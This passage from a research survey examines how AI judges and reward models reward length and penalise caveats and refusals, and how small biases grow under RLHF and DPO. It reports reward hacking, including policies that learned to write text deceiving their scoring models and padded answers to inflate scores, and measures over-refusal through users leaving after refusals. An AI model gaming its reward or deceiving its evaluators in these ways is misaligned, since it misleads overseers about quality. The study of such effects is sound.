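$$P(\text{win}) = \beta_0 + \beta_D D + \beta_L L + \dots$$

Here $D$ is 1 if the answer has an ethical disclaimer and 0 if not, and $L$ is its length, measured in standard deviations from the average. The remaining terms cover the other features. A disclaimer changes the chance of winning by $\beta_D$, and each standard deviation of extra length changes it by $\beta_L$. The two cancel when

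$$L^{*} = -\frac{\beta_D}{\beta_L}$$

For GPT-4o, $\beta_D$ is −0.049 and $\beta_L$ is 0.058, so the break-even length is 0.049 / 0.058, or about 0.84 standard deviations.

| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical disclaimer, change in chance of winning | −6.3 points | −4.9 | −10.6 |
| Technical disclaimer | −9.0 | −5.6 | −12.4 |
| One standard deviation of extra length | +10.8 | +5.8 | +13.5 |
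| Length that offsets an ethical disclaimer | 0.58 standard deviations | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Length that offsets a technical disclaimer | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Suppose, for illustration, that one standard deviation of length is 200 words. An answer with an ethical disclaimer would then need about 170 extra words to offset the penalty from GPT-4o and about 115 to offset the penalty from users. A 15-word disclaimer would lose 4.9 points with GPT-4o and gain back less than half a point through its added length. On these figures, a short caveat lowers the score with both GPT-4o and users, and a policy would score higher by lengthening the answer and leaving the caveat out.

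The standard error of GPT-4o's disclaimer penalty alone means its break-even length could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 standard deviations, so the three columns don't differ reliably. Pasch's coefficients are also only associations, because the regression doesn't account for which model wrote each answer. If weaker models add more disclaimers, some of the penalty is due to their other faults. The regression explains only 4% to 8% of the variation in outcomes, so length, refusals and disclaimers together are weak predictors of which answer wins a typical comparison.

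### Pairs on which people disagree

A Chatbot Arena vote records one person's choice, so it can't show whether others would have chosen differently. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used two datasets in which several people compared each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

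They then read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. The most common cause was verbosity, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. For example, when asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and annotators disagreed over which answer they preferred. People choose longer answers more often on average, but a large group prefers shorter ones.

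An ideal judge would call more ties on pairs where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge with a standard pairwise prompt, and it picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where people disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2 the rates were 57.3% and 64.6%. Even when most annotators had called a tie, the judge picked a winner in 43% of MultiPref pairs and 52% of HelpSteer2 pairs. If a developer trains on these verdicts, the training data will treat matters of taste as clear preferences.

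Zhang and colleagues also examined refusals, using the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and came from a set of prompts about harmful subjects. When one answer complied and the other refused, the judge chose the one that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. They found the same tendency in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model. For 21 of its 50 most divisive prompts, one answer complied and another refused, and the judge preferred the one that complied every time. These results, like Pasch's, are evidence against a general preference for refusals.

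The judge was much less neutral between two refusals:

| Feature present in only one of the two refusals | That refusal wins | It loses |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% |
| Suggests a solution of its own | 74% | 22% |
| Criticises the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% |
| States plainly that it can't comply | 22% | 71% |

Judges preferred refusals that offered something, such as advice, to bare refusals by a wide margin. Many users might share that preference, though human annotators had disagreed on every pair in this set. The judges' preference for criticism is harder to defend, and it fits Pasch's suggestion that users, unlike judges, find ethical refusals moralising. Zhang and colleagues did not control for length, and refusals that give advice are usually longer, so part of the preference for them could reflect judges' known bias toward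 longer text.

When a request is ambiguous, a model can reasonably either ask what the user meant or cover several possible meanings. A judge scoring one answer at a time gave answers that covered several meanings an average of 8.48 out of 10, and clarifying questions 6.94. In the controlled test of vagueness, judges also favoured the answers that covered more ground.

### Length in votes and in verdicts

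People also favour longer answers, so a judge's preference for length matters most where it exceeds theirs. In Pasch's regression, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with a gain of 13.5 points with Llama, 10.8 with users and 5.8 with GPT-4o. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven other judges with Chatbot Arena voters on 14 features, and length produced the largest discrepancy for every judge. The discrepancy for GPT-4.1 was about a quarter of that for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano.

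In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in ten Indian languages. They collected answers from 30 models to questions about health, finance and local culture. Workers at Karya, a data company that recruits mainly in rural and marginalised communities, compared 21,690 pairs of answers on their phones. Three workers judged each pair, and so did GPT-4.

Both GPT-4 and the workers preferred longer answers. When two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, the longer one won about 60% of the time with GPT-4 and slightly more often with people. The advantage shrank once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers had capped answers at 300 words, and they suspect that the longest ones contained gibberish, because many models write these languages poorly. The answers were not edited to differ only in length, so the longer ones probably deserved some of their wins.

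In *AudioJudge*, Manakul and colleagues found that speech judges favoured the longer of two answers that people had rated equal. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the comparison cannot show a human preference for length because it includes only pairs in which voters preferred neither answer. The voters had also read the answers as text on Chatbot Arena, while the judges received them as speech. A long answer takes more time to hear than to skim, so listeners might have liked the longer answers less than readers did.

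The two results are compatible if judges and people respond similarly to length when one answer is better, but differently when the answers are about equal. People can then call a tie, which judges seldom do. In PARIKSHA, among pairs where people had found made-up information in both answers, GPT-4 named a winner in 87% and people in 53%. A judge that picks a winner between equally good answers may do so by length. Training pairs are often close in quality, so they may be more like the pairs in the spoken test than those in PARIKSHA, which often matched a strong model with a weak one.

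### Whether votes are the right standard

All of these comparisons treat people's choices as the reference, so a judge's measured bias depends partly on whose choices are used. In MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits of tone and style a set of preferences rewards, found that all three largely rewarded the same traits, the experts least strongly and GPT-4 Turbo most strongly. GPT-4 Turbo therefore appears to exaggerate people's preferences more when it is compared with the experts than with the non-experts. The task also matters, since EMBER's graders, who had an answer key, ignored the uncertainty markers that annotators without one tend to dislike.

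Votes on refusals are also hard to interpret, because the voter on Chatbot Arena is the person whose request the model refused. A vote against a refusal shows that the user didn't get what they wanted, whether or not the refusal was justified. Other people whom an answer might harm have no vote. Pasch doesn't say whether users or judges are right, but he notes that refusals can protect vulnerable users, such as minors, and that developers may have legal duties to refuse. Deciding whether the judges' leniency toward refusals is an error would require separating refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones, which Pasch's categories don't do.

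Judges can also be checked against what users do after a refusal, which doesn't rely on votes. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of chats with 15 models to measure whether a refusal makes people leave a conversation. People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue regardless of the model's reply, so Kireyev accounted for the prompts. With Koala-13B, an early open chat model, users were 21 points less likely to send another message after a refusal, but only about 3 points of that difference remained after the adjustment.

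His method exploits the randomness in how models write. Given the same prompt, a model may refuse one user and answer another. In one case, ten conversations opened with an identical request for a story in which one film character hypnotises another, and GPT-4 Turbo refused nine of them and complied with one. The users wrote the same words, so the difference in treatment is close to chance. Across the whole log, Kireyev used the content of each prompt and a score for its riskiness to estimate

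$$\tau = E\left[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\,\right]$$

where $T = 1$ means that the model refused, $Y(1)$ is 1 if the user sends another message after the refusal and 0 if not, and $Y(0)$ is what the same user would have done had the model answered. The result is the average effect of refusing on the conversations in which a refusal occurred.

Kireyev analysed each model separately for each group of users, and thirteen of these combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. Refusals lowered the share of users who continued by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points in seven combinations and had no clear effect in the other six. One of those six involved the original Llama 13B, the only model in the group without chat or safety training.

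| Model and users | Effect of a refusal on the chance of another message |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 |
| GPT-4o, general users | −7.6 |
| GPT-4o, sample weighted towards risky prompts | −2.9 |
| Llama 13B, no chat training | +0.3 (not significant) |

These effects support Pasch's finding about users, since people also react to refusals outside a voting task. But the effects vary much more than a single penalty in votes suggests. The same version of GPT-4o lost more than twice as many users per refusal in general traffic as in the riskier sample, so part of the effect depends on who is asking. Votes and departures also measure different things, because an Arena voter sees the refusal next to another model's answer, which may show what the refusal withheld, while an ordinary user sees only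 the refusal.

Users who stay in a conversation after a refusal are not necessarily satisfied. Kireyev had a language model sort the messages that users sent after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request and another 20% tried to get round the refusal, for example by giving the model a fictional role. Kireyev therefore treats his negative estimates as a minimum for the loss of satisfied users.

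The estimates could be biased if anything besides prompt content and riskiness, such as the phrasing of an attempted workaround, affects both the refusal and the user's reaction. The users in both logs were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and all the conversations were in English. Kireyev also relied on a language model to decide which replies were refusals. When he repeated the analysis with a different classifier, six of the seven negative effects remained significant. Models that refuse very predictably are the hardest to measure, because the method needs prompts that were sometimes refused and sometimes not. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of risky prompts, and its estimate was too imprecise to include in the main results.

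Kireyev points out that the same design would work for hedging and verbosity, which also vary when a model answers the same prompt twice. *RAW* estimates only the effect of refusals, so it can't show whether a model loses users when it adds a caveat.

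## How a small bias in labels becomes a large change in answers

A judge that picks the answer with a caveat (any uncertainty marker or disclaimer) in 55% of otherwise equal pairs is close to neutral, and a developer who checked its agreement with human votes would hardly notice the bias. Training on its verdicts can still produce a policy that adds caveats to most of its answers, or it can leave the policy almost unchanged. The outcome depends on how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point, and the size of this effect can be calculated from the formulas behind preference training.

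### From a 55% preference to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model turns a win rate into a gap between hidden scores. If two answers are equal except that one carries a caveat, the whole gap comes from the caveat. Call that gap $b$:

$$0.55 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

A reward model trained on many such labels should score an answer about 0.20 higher when it has a caveat. If the judge picks the answer with the caveat in only 45% of pairs, $b$ is −0.20 and the caveat lowers the policy's reward by the same amount.

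### The pull toward the starting model

In reinforcement learning, the penalty for drifting from the frozen starting model is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that model's. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A larger $\beta$ penalizes the same divergence more, which holds the policy closer to the starting model.

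Suppose the starting model adds a caveat to a share $p$ of its answers and the trained policy to a share $q$. If nothing else about the answers changes, training maximises

$$J(q) = q\,b - \beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward that caveats bring in, and the bracket is the KL divergence. At the best $q$, the reward for a few more caveats exactly equals the extra penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

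$$b = \beta\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\,b/\beta}$$

The odds of a caveat are $p/(1-p)$, and training multiplies them by $e^{b/\beta}$. Lambert derives the general version, in which the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

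If a model adds a caveat to 20% of its answers, the odds of a caveat are 0.25. With $b = 0.20$ and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies those odds by about 7.4, to 1.86, so 65% of answers then have a caveat. The table gives the share for other judges and other values of $\beta$.

| Judge picks the caveated answer | $b$ | Share at $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of pairs | −0.20 | 17% | 14% | 3% |
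| 52% | +0.08 | 21% | 23% | 36% |
| 55% | +0.20 | 23% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% | +0.41 | 27% | 36% | 94% |

None of these judges changes the policy much if training pulls it strongly toward the starting model. If the pull is weak, a model trained with a judge that prefers the answer with a caveat 45% of the time almost never adds one, while a model trained with a judge that prefers it 55% of the time usually does.

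DPO has the same optimum. It scores an answer as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing it to the starting model's. To match a 55% preference for the answer with a caveat, the two answers' scores must differ by 0.20, so the logarithms must differ by $0.20/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy has to raise the odds of a caveat more than sevenfold.

The measured effects of the pull toward the starting model are less regular. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B policies against reward models and tripled the penalty weight from 0.04 to 0.12. On one question-answering dataset, the average answer fell from 230 tokens (word fragments) to 120, compared with 100 for the starting model. The average went from 257 to 250 on a technical dataset, where answers were already close to the length limit, and from 94 to 97 on chat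 data. Larger weights kept training from converging.

### Keeping the better of two answers

Some developers use the judge more simply. They sample several answers to each prompt, keep the best, and fine-tune the model on what they kept, a method called rejection sampling. Suppose they sample two answers from the same 20% model and let the 55% judge choose. Both answers have a caveat in 4% of cases and neither does in 64%, so the judge's lean matters only in the remaining 32%:

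$$0.04 + 0.32 \times 0.55 = 0.216$$

The share of answers with a caveat rises from 20% to 21.6%. Even a judge that always chose an answer with a caveat over one without would raise it only to 36%, because it can't pick a caveat that the model didn't write. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning usually moves a policy further from its starting model than choosing the best of several samples does.

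The effect compounds, however, if the developer repeats the procedure with the new model. Each round raises the odds of a caveat by about 10%, so around twenty rounds would bring the share of answers with a caveat to roughly 65%, about the same as one training run at $\beta = 0.1$.

Replacing the judge with a reward model can also strengthen the effect. A judge that leans 55% to 45% still picks the plain answer almost half the time, but a reward model always gives the same answer the same score. If two answers differed only in the caveat, the reward model would always score the one with the caveat higher, and the share of answers with the caveat would reach 36% after a single round. Real answers differ in many other ways, so the share would fall between the judge's result and 36%.

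### Where the assumptions break

The calculation assumes that caveats are unrelated to anything else the judge rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a more general theory that drops this assumption. They developed it for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but it applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here. In the notation above, training multiplies the odds by

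$$\frac{E\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{caveat}\right]}{E\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{no caveat}\right]}$$

where each $E$ is an average over the starting model's answers of that kind. If the two groups differ only by a constant $b$, this reduces to $e^{b/\beta}$. If caveated answers also tend to be weaker in other ways, their lower scores count against caveats too, and the share can fall even though the judge likes caveats.

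Because the formula averages exponentials, rare high scores can outweigh frequent low ones. Suppose 20% of answers contain caveats before training. Plain answers all score 0, while 90% of caveated answers score −0.5 and 10% score +1.5, so caveated answers score lower on average, at −0.3. At $\beta = 1$ their share stays at about 20%, but at $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 37%, because training favours the few caveated answers that scored well.

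A bias that varies from pair to pair causes a different problem. Shapira and colleagues show that, under a strong pull, the direction of the change depends on the average of the log-odds, $\ln(w/(1-w))$, where $w$ is the chance that the caveated answer wins a given pair. The overall win rate can point the other way. For example, a judge might pick the caveated answer 60% of the time in nine kinds of question out of ten, and 2% of the time in the tenth. The caveated answer would then win 54% of all pairs, but the average log-odds would be slightly negative, so training would reduce caveats a little.

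The change also depends on how the starting share varies across prompts. A model that always adds a caveat to medical questions, a fifth of its traffic, and never adds one elsewhere has an average of 20%, but the odds formula leaves that average unchanged. If the model instead adds caveats to 40% of answers on half the prompts and to none on the other half, the 55% judge at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the average to 42%, compared with 65% if every prompt started at 20%. Any uneven spread makes the average change smaller, so the figures in the table are upper limits for a model that starts at 20% overall.

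Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum, which usually makes the change smaller. DPO can also make the change larger. Each stored pair has one winner, so a 55% preference exists only across many pairs, and a policy that memorises individual labels can keep widening the gap between winners and losers. Lambert adds that DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer, which may raise the probability of answers that appear nowhere in the data. The formula can't predict how many caveats those answers contain.

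Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction on sycophancy rather than caveats. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model sample several answers per question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. The test supports the predicted direction of the effect but provides little evidence about its size, which is the most sensitive part of the caveat example.

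Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops a feature from spreading, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that has the feature. In the simple case the penalty is $b$. The correction needs a reliable detector for the feature, and they did not test it in a training run.

### Caveats that arrive as extra text

Controlled tests suggest that many judges reward length and mark down uncertainty markers. Such a judge can still increase the number of caveats if the caveats come with enough extra text. Let $a$ be the reward for each extra word, $\Delta L$ the number of extra words that accompany a caveat, and $c$ the penalty for the caveat itself. The net advantage is

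$$b = a\,\Delta L - c$$

so caveats spread when $\Delta L > c/a$. Pasch's break-even lengths for disclaimers are estimates of $c/a$.

Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time when the difference is 100 words, and prefers the answer with a caveat 40% of the time when the lengths are equal. Each effect is 0.41 in log-odds, and they act in opposite directions, so a caveat that adds 100 words breaks even. A caveat that adds 50 words has a net advantage of −0.20, and one that adds 150 words has +0.20. These match the judges in the worked example that pick the caveated answer 45% and 55% of the time, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the share of caveats would fall to 3% in the first case and rise to 65% in the second.

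"I think" adds only two words, so with this judge the gain from length could never offset the penalty for hedging, but it could for a whole paragraph on exceptions, risks and when to consult a professional. A policy trained on these verdicts might therefore write more certain-sounding sentences while adding more warnings to its answers.

The condition assumes that the policy can get the extra words only by writing answers with caveats. If it can write equally long answers without caveats, those score higher. Suppose 5% of the starting model's plain answers are also 150 words longer than the rest. The share of answers with caveats then rises from 20% to 25% at $\beta = 0.5$, but falls to 8% at $\beta = 0.1$, because the weaker pull toward the starting model lets the policy move to the long plain answers. Bundling raises the number of caveats most when the starting model seldom writes long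 answers without them.

It also requires a reward that grows with length. Singhal and colleagues found correlations between reward and length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 in the three datasets they studied. Other reward models penalise padding in mathematics, where the caveat's extra length would lower the reward.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A biased reward can improve a policy before making it worse. Suppose 60% of a model's answers get to the point, which is worth 1 to both the judge and the user. Independently of this, 20% of answers contain caveats. The judge adds 0.20 to an answer with caveats, but the caveats reduce its value to the user by 0.5. Applying the odds formula to both features gives the following averages.

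| | Starting model | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that get to the point | 60% | 80% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers with a caveat | 20% | 23% | 33% | 65% | 93% |
| Score from the judge | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| Value to the user | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

At first the policy improves because it stops giving answers that don't address the question. Once nearly every answer does, only adding caveats can raise the score, and the answers become less useful to the user while the judge's score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which is a form of reward hacking.

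*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same curve in real training runs. The study used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference for quality and fine-tuned judges to predict GPT-OSS-120B's scores, which ran from 0 to 9. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and their scores were the reward for training three small policies. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. In every run with a judge that scored answers without reasoning first, the policy's score from GPT-OSS-120B peaked and then fell. With larger judges, the peak was higher and the fall came later. The largest judge had agreed closely with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed test (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this did not prevent the fall.

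The runs had no drift penalty by default. When Liu and colleagues added one with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, the policies still over-optimised. These weights are not comparable with $\beta$ in the worked example, because the training method rescaled the rewards. It sampled eight answers to each prompt, subtracted their average score and divided by their standard deviation. If two of the eight have a caveat and the answers are otherwise equal, those two score 2.3 higher than the rest after rescaling, whether the scoring model originally gave the caveat 0.5 points or 0.05. A slight bias therefore has the most influence on prompts where the answers hardly differ.

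Lambert expects a stronger penalty to reduce over-optimisation at a given distance from the starting model. In the example above, $\beta$ only determines where on the curve the policy stops. A strong enough penalty would stop it near the peak, but finding the peak requires a measure of quality that doesn't share the judge's bias.

It is hard to find a measure that doesn't share the bias in the training labels. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of preference data in half and trained one reward model on each part. When they trained a policy against the first model, its gains stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. This setup detects a policy that exploits accidents in one half of the data, but a constant lean toward caveats would be present in both halves, so both scores would rise together. Liu and colleagues had a similar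 problem when they trained policies with scoring models that reasoned before giving a score. The policies' scores from a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, also kept rising, but the best-scoring policy had learned to write text that deceived both models.

### What the formula still needs

To apply the odds formula to a real policy, a developer would need $b$ for caveats, measured on pairs of equally good answers from that policy. None of the studies cited here reports $b$ for answers sampled from a policy in training. Applying the bundling condition also requires the reward for each extra word at fixed content. Singhal and colleagues report correlations between length and score, but not how much each word adds. The studies also don't report how many extra words usually accompany a chat model's caveats, or how often the model writes long answers without caveats.

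The effective strength of the pull is equally uncertain. The $\beta$ in a configuration file is a poor guide when training stops early or rescales rewards. A developer could estimate it from any feature whose $b$ is known, by counting how often the feature appears before and after training:

$$\beta_{\text{effective}} = \frac{b}{\ln\dfrac{q}{1-q} - \ln\dfrac{p}{1-p}}$$

If $b$ is 0.20 and the share goes from 20% to 30%, the effective $\beta$ is about 0.37. Markdown headings would be a convenient feature for this estimate, because several judges strongly prefer them when the content is identical and a short script can count them.

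## Training runs in which answers grow longer

Length is easy to count, so it is a clear way to check how far a bias in the labels carries into a trained policy. Answers grew longer in most of the training runs described here, whether people, a model or no one had compared the answers used as training data. In one small run, training on a judge's labels made answers much shorter.

### Human labels, upvotes and prompted pairs

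In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B against three reward models, each with a different source of labels. For WebGPT, a set of long answers to general questions, people chose the better answer. For Stack, a set of technical questions, the better answer was the one with more upvotes. For RLCD, a set of conversations, a model wrote the rejected answers under instructions such as to be unhelpful, and nobody compared the answers.

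Answers grew longer in all three settings, and on WebGPT their average length more than doubled. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. The part of the gain that disappears in this comparison is the share due to length:

$$\text{length share} = 1 - \frac{\text{average gain within length groups}}{\text{total gain}}$$

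Length accounted for 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit. The 98% is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same groups. The WebGPT figure was 85% with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which produced more overlap. The method also counts the effect of anything that comes with length, including useful detail, as an effect of length.

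The preference data had only a slight bias towards longer answers, which were preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet the correlation between reward and length was strongest on WebGPT, where that bias was weakest. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models during training and found that they had low confidence on most pairs. When confidence was high, the models usually gave the longer answer the higher reward, even when the shorter one was labelled as better.

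They then removed the reward model and rewarded length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators, which are judges built on OpenAI models, compared the results with the starting model's answers. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
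|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length as the only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length as the only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences. The annotators' bias toward length can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD they preferred the length-trained model's answers to longer ones from the starting model. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model blocks repetitive filler, so the model has to write more descriptive answers. If so, some of the added length was real content, even though the reward measured only length.

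### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels directly by training two reward models on the same pairs of summaries, one with the original human labels and the other with labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. They then trained the same small starting model against each reward model. Its summaries averaged 132 characters before this training, 161 after training against the human-label reward model and 164 after training against the AI-label one.

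The added length explains more than half of each trained policy's advantage with human raters. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted a rater's choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, and took its prediction for summaries of equal length.

| Comparison with the starting model | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, AI labels | 71% | 59% |
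| Summaries, human labels | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries, small judge scoring directly during training | 74% | 65% |
| Helpful dialogue, AI labels | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, human labels | 64% | 61% |

The correction took 12 points from each summary policy. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement after the length correction. The researchers call the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has captured how length affects raters. It may also remove credit for useful content, since a summary with 30 more characters can cover another point.

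AI labels therefore lengthened summaries by only three characters more than human labels did. This is evidence against blaming AI judges in particular for longer answers, but it comes from one task with short outputs. The judge, PaLM 2 Large, was also unusual by current standards because it had been tuned to follow instructions but had never gone through reinforcement learning. If judges learn their preference for length from RLHF, as Hu and colleagues suspect, labels from a current chat model might have lengthened the summaries more.

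Both policies also tended to end their summaries with stray periods and spaces. Lee and colleagues suspected reward hacking and deleted the symbols before the raters saw the summaries.

### A judge that shortened answers

Whether answers grow longer or shorter in training depends on the judge. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried to make Qwen3-0.6B, a small Chinese model, write less formulaically. The model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts that asked for texts of about 300 characters. GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, then judged pairs of these answers twice, with their order swapped the second time. Qian kept the pairs on which both verdicts agreed and used them for DPO, without a reward model.

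In 68% of those pairs, the judge chose the shorter answer. Training on 240 of them cut the median answer length from 237 characters to 75. The odds formula would predict a large change at Qian's $\beta$ of 0.1, although the pairs differed in more than length. The judge may have had good reason to prefer short answers, because the fault it cited most often was repetition, and a model this small tends to repeat itself when it writes more.

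In a first run on 89 pairs, the trained model's answers won 83% of comparisons with the starting model's, counting ties as half, and the repetition disappeared. But their median length had already fallen to 151 characters. Qian rejected the model with 75-character answers because it failed a length check set in advance, so its win rate is unknown.

### A reward model of mixed origin

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on prompts that people had sent to Chatbot Arena. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, and not from a prompted judge. The title of the report that introduced Skywork-Reward-V2 describes its preference data as the product of "human-AI synergy", so the run isn't a test of human labels alone or AI labels alone.

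The results come from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. In Arena-Hard, a judge compares answers to demanding user requests, with no adjustment for length. The AlpacaEval version adjusts for length by adding it to a regression that predicts the judge's preference, leaving the part that length can't explain (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RRM*). The table includes a length correction called GR³, which the next part of this section describes.

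| Model | Arena-Hard score | Tokens per answer | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary training | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Training with GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Ordinary training | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Training with GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

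Ordinary training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard. It raised Qwen3-4B's Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its score on a length-controlled benchmark by six points. The two benchmarks use different prompts, but a developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have seen a large improvement.

Answers can also grow longer when rewards don't depend on preferences. In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on mathematics, with rewards only for correct final answers, lengthened its solutions from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens on one benchmark with no gain in accuracy, but shortened them on a harder one. Li and colleagues attribute the growth to inefficient reasoning, in which a longer chain of steps slightly raises the chance of a correct answer.

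The changes in length across all these preference-trained policies don't line up with who supplied the labels:

| Policy and task | Source of preferences | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, WebGPT | Human annotators | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | +130% |
| Llama-7B, Stack | Upvotes | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | +27% |
| Llama-7B, RLCD | Prompted pairs | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | +59% |
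| PaLM 2 XS, summaries | Human annotators | 132 characters | 161 characters | +22% |
| PaLM 2 XS, summaries | PaLM 2 Large | 132 characters | 164 characters | +24% |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 1,171 tokens | 2,343 tokens | +100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Chinese texts | GLM-5.3-Flash | 237 characters | 75 characters | −68% |

The two PaLM 2 rows are the only pair in which just the labels differ. Differences between other rows could come from the model, the task, the length limit or the strength of the drift penalty.

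### Taking length out of the reward model

Developers can correct for length in the benchmark, the reward model, the reward itself or the training pairs. Length-controlled scoring changes only the benchmark, so it exposes padding but doesn't stop a policy from learning to pad. The other corrections act during training, and their results help show where the extra length comes from.

*ODIN* (2024) splits the reward model's output into a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. During training, their sum has to predict which answer people preferred. An added term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, pushes the two scores apart:

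$$\left|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\right| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\rho$ is the correlation over a batch of answers. The term is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term makes the two scores draw on different parts of the network's internal representation. The policy then trains on the quality score alone.

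The human labels came from the OpenAssistant dataset, where people preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Without its length score, the reward model was almost as accurate as an ordinary one (69.2% against 70.1%), while its rank correlation with length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01. The ordinary reward model's correlation with length therefore added little to its accuracy. Eight students compared answers from the *ODIN* policies with answers of the same average length from policies trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty, and they preferred *ODIN* at all three lengths tested.

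The correction was incomplete. When people preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary reward model also scored it higher 39.3% of the time and *ODIN* did so 45.4% of the time, which is still worse than guessing. This may be because the correlation covers answers to many different questions, so it can be zero overall while the model still favours the longer of two answers to the same question.

### Rebalancing the training data

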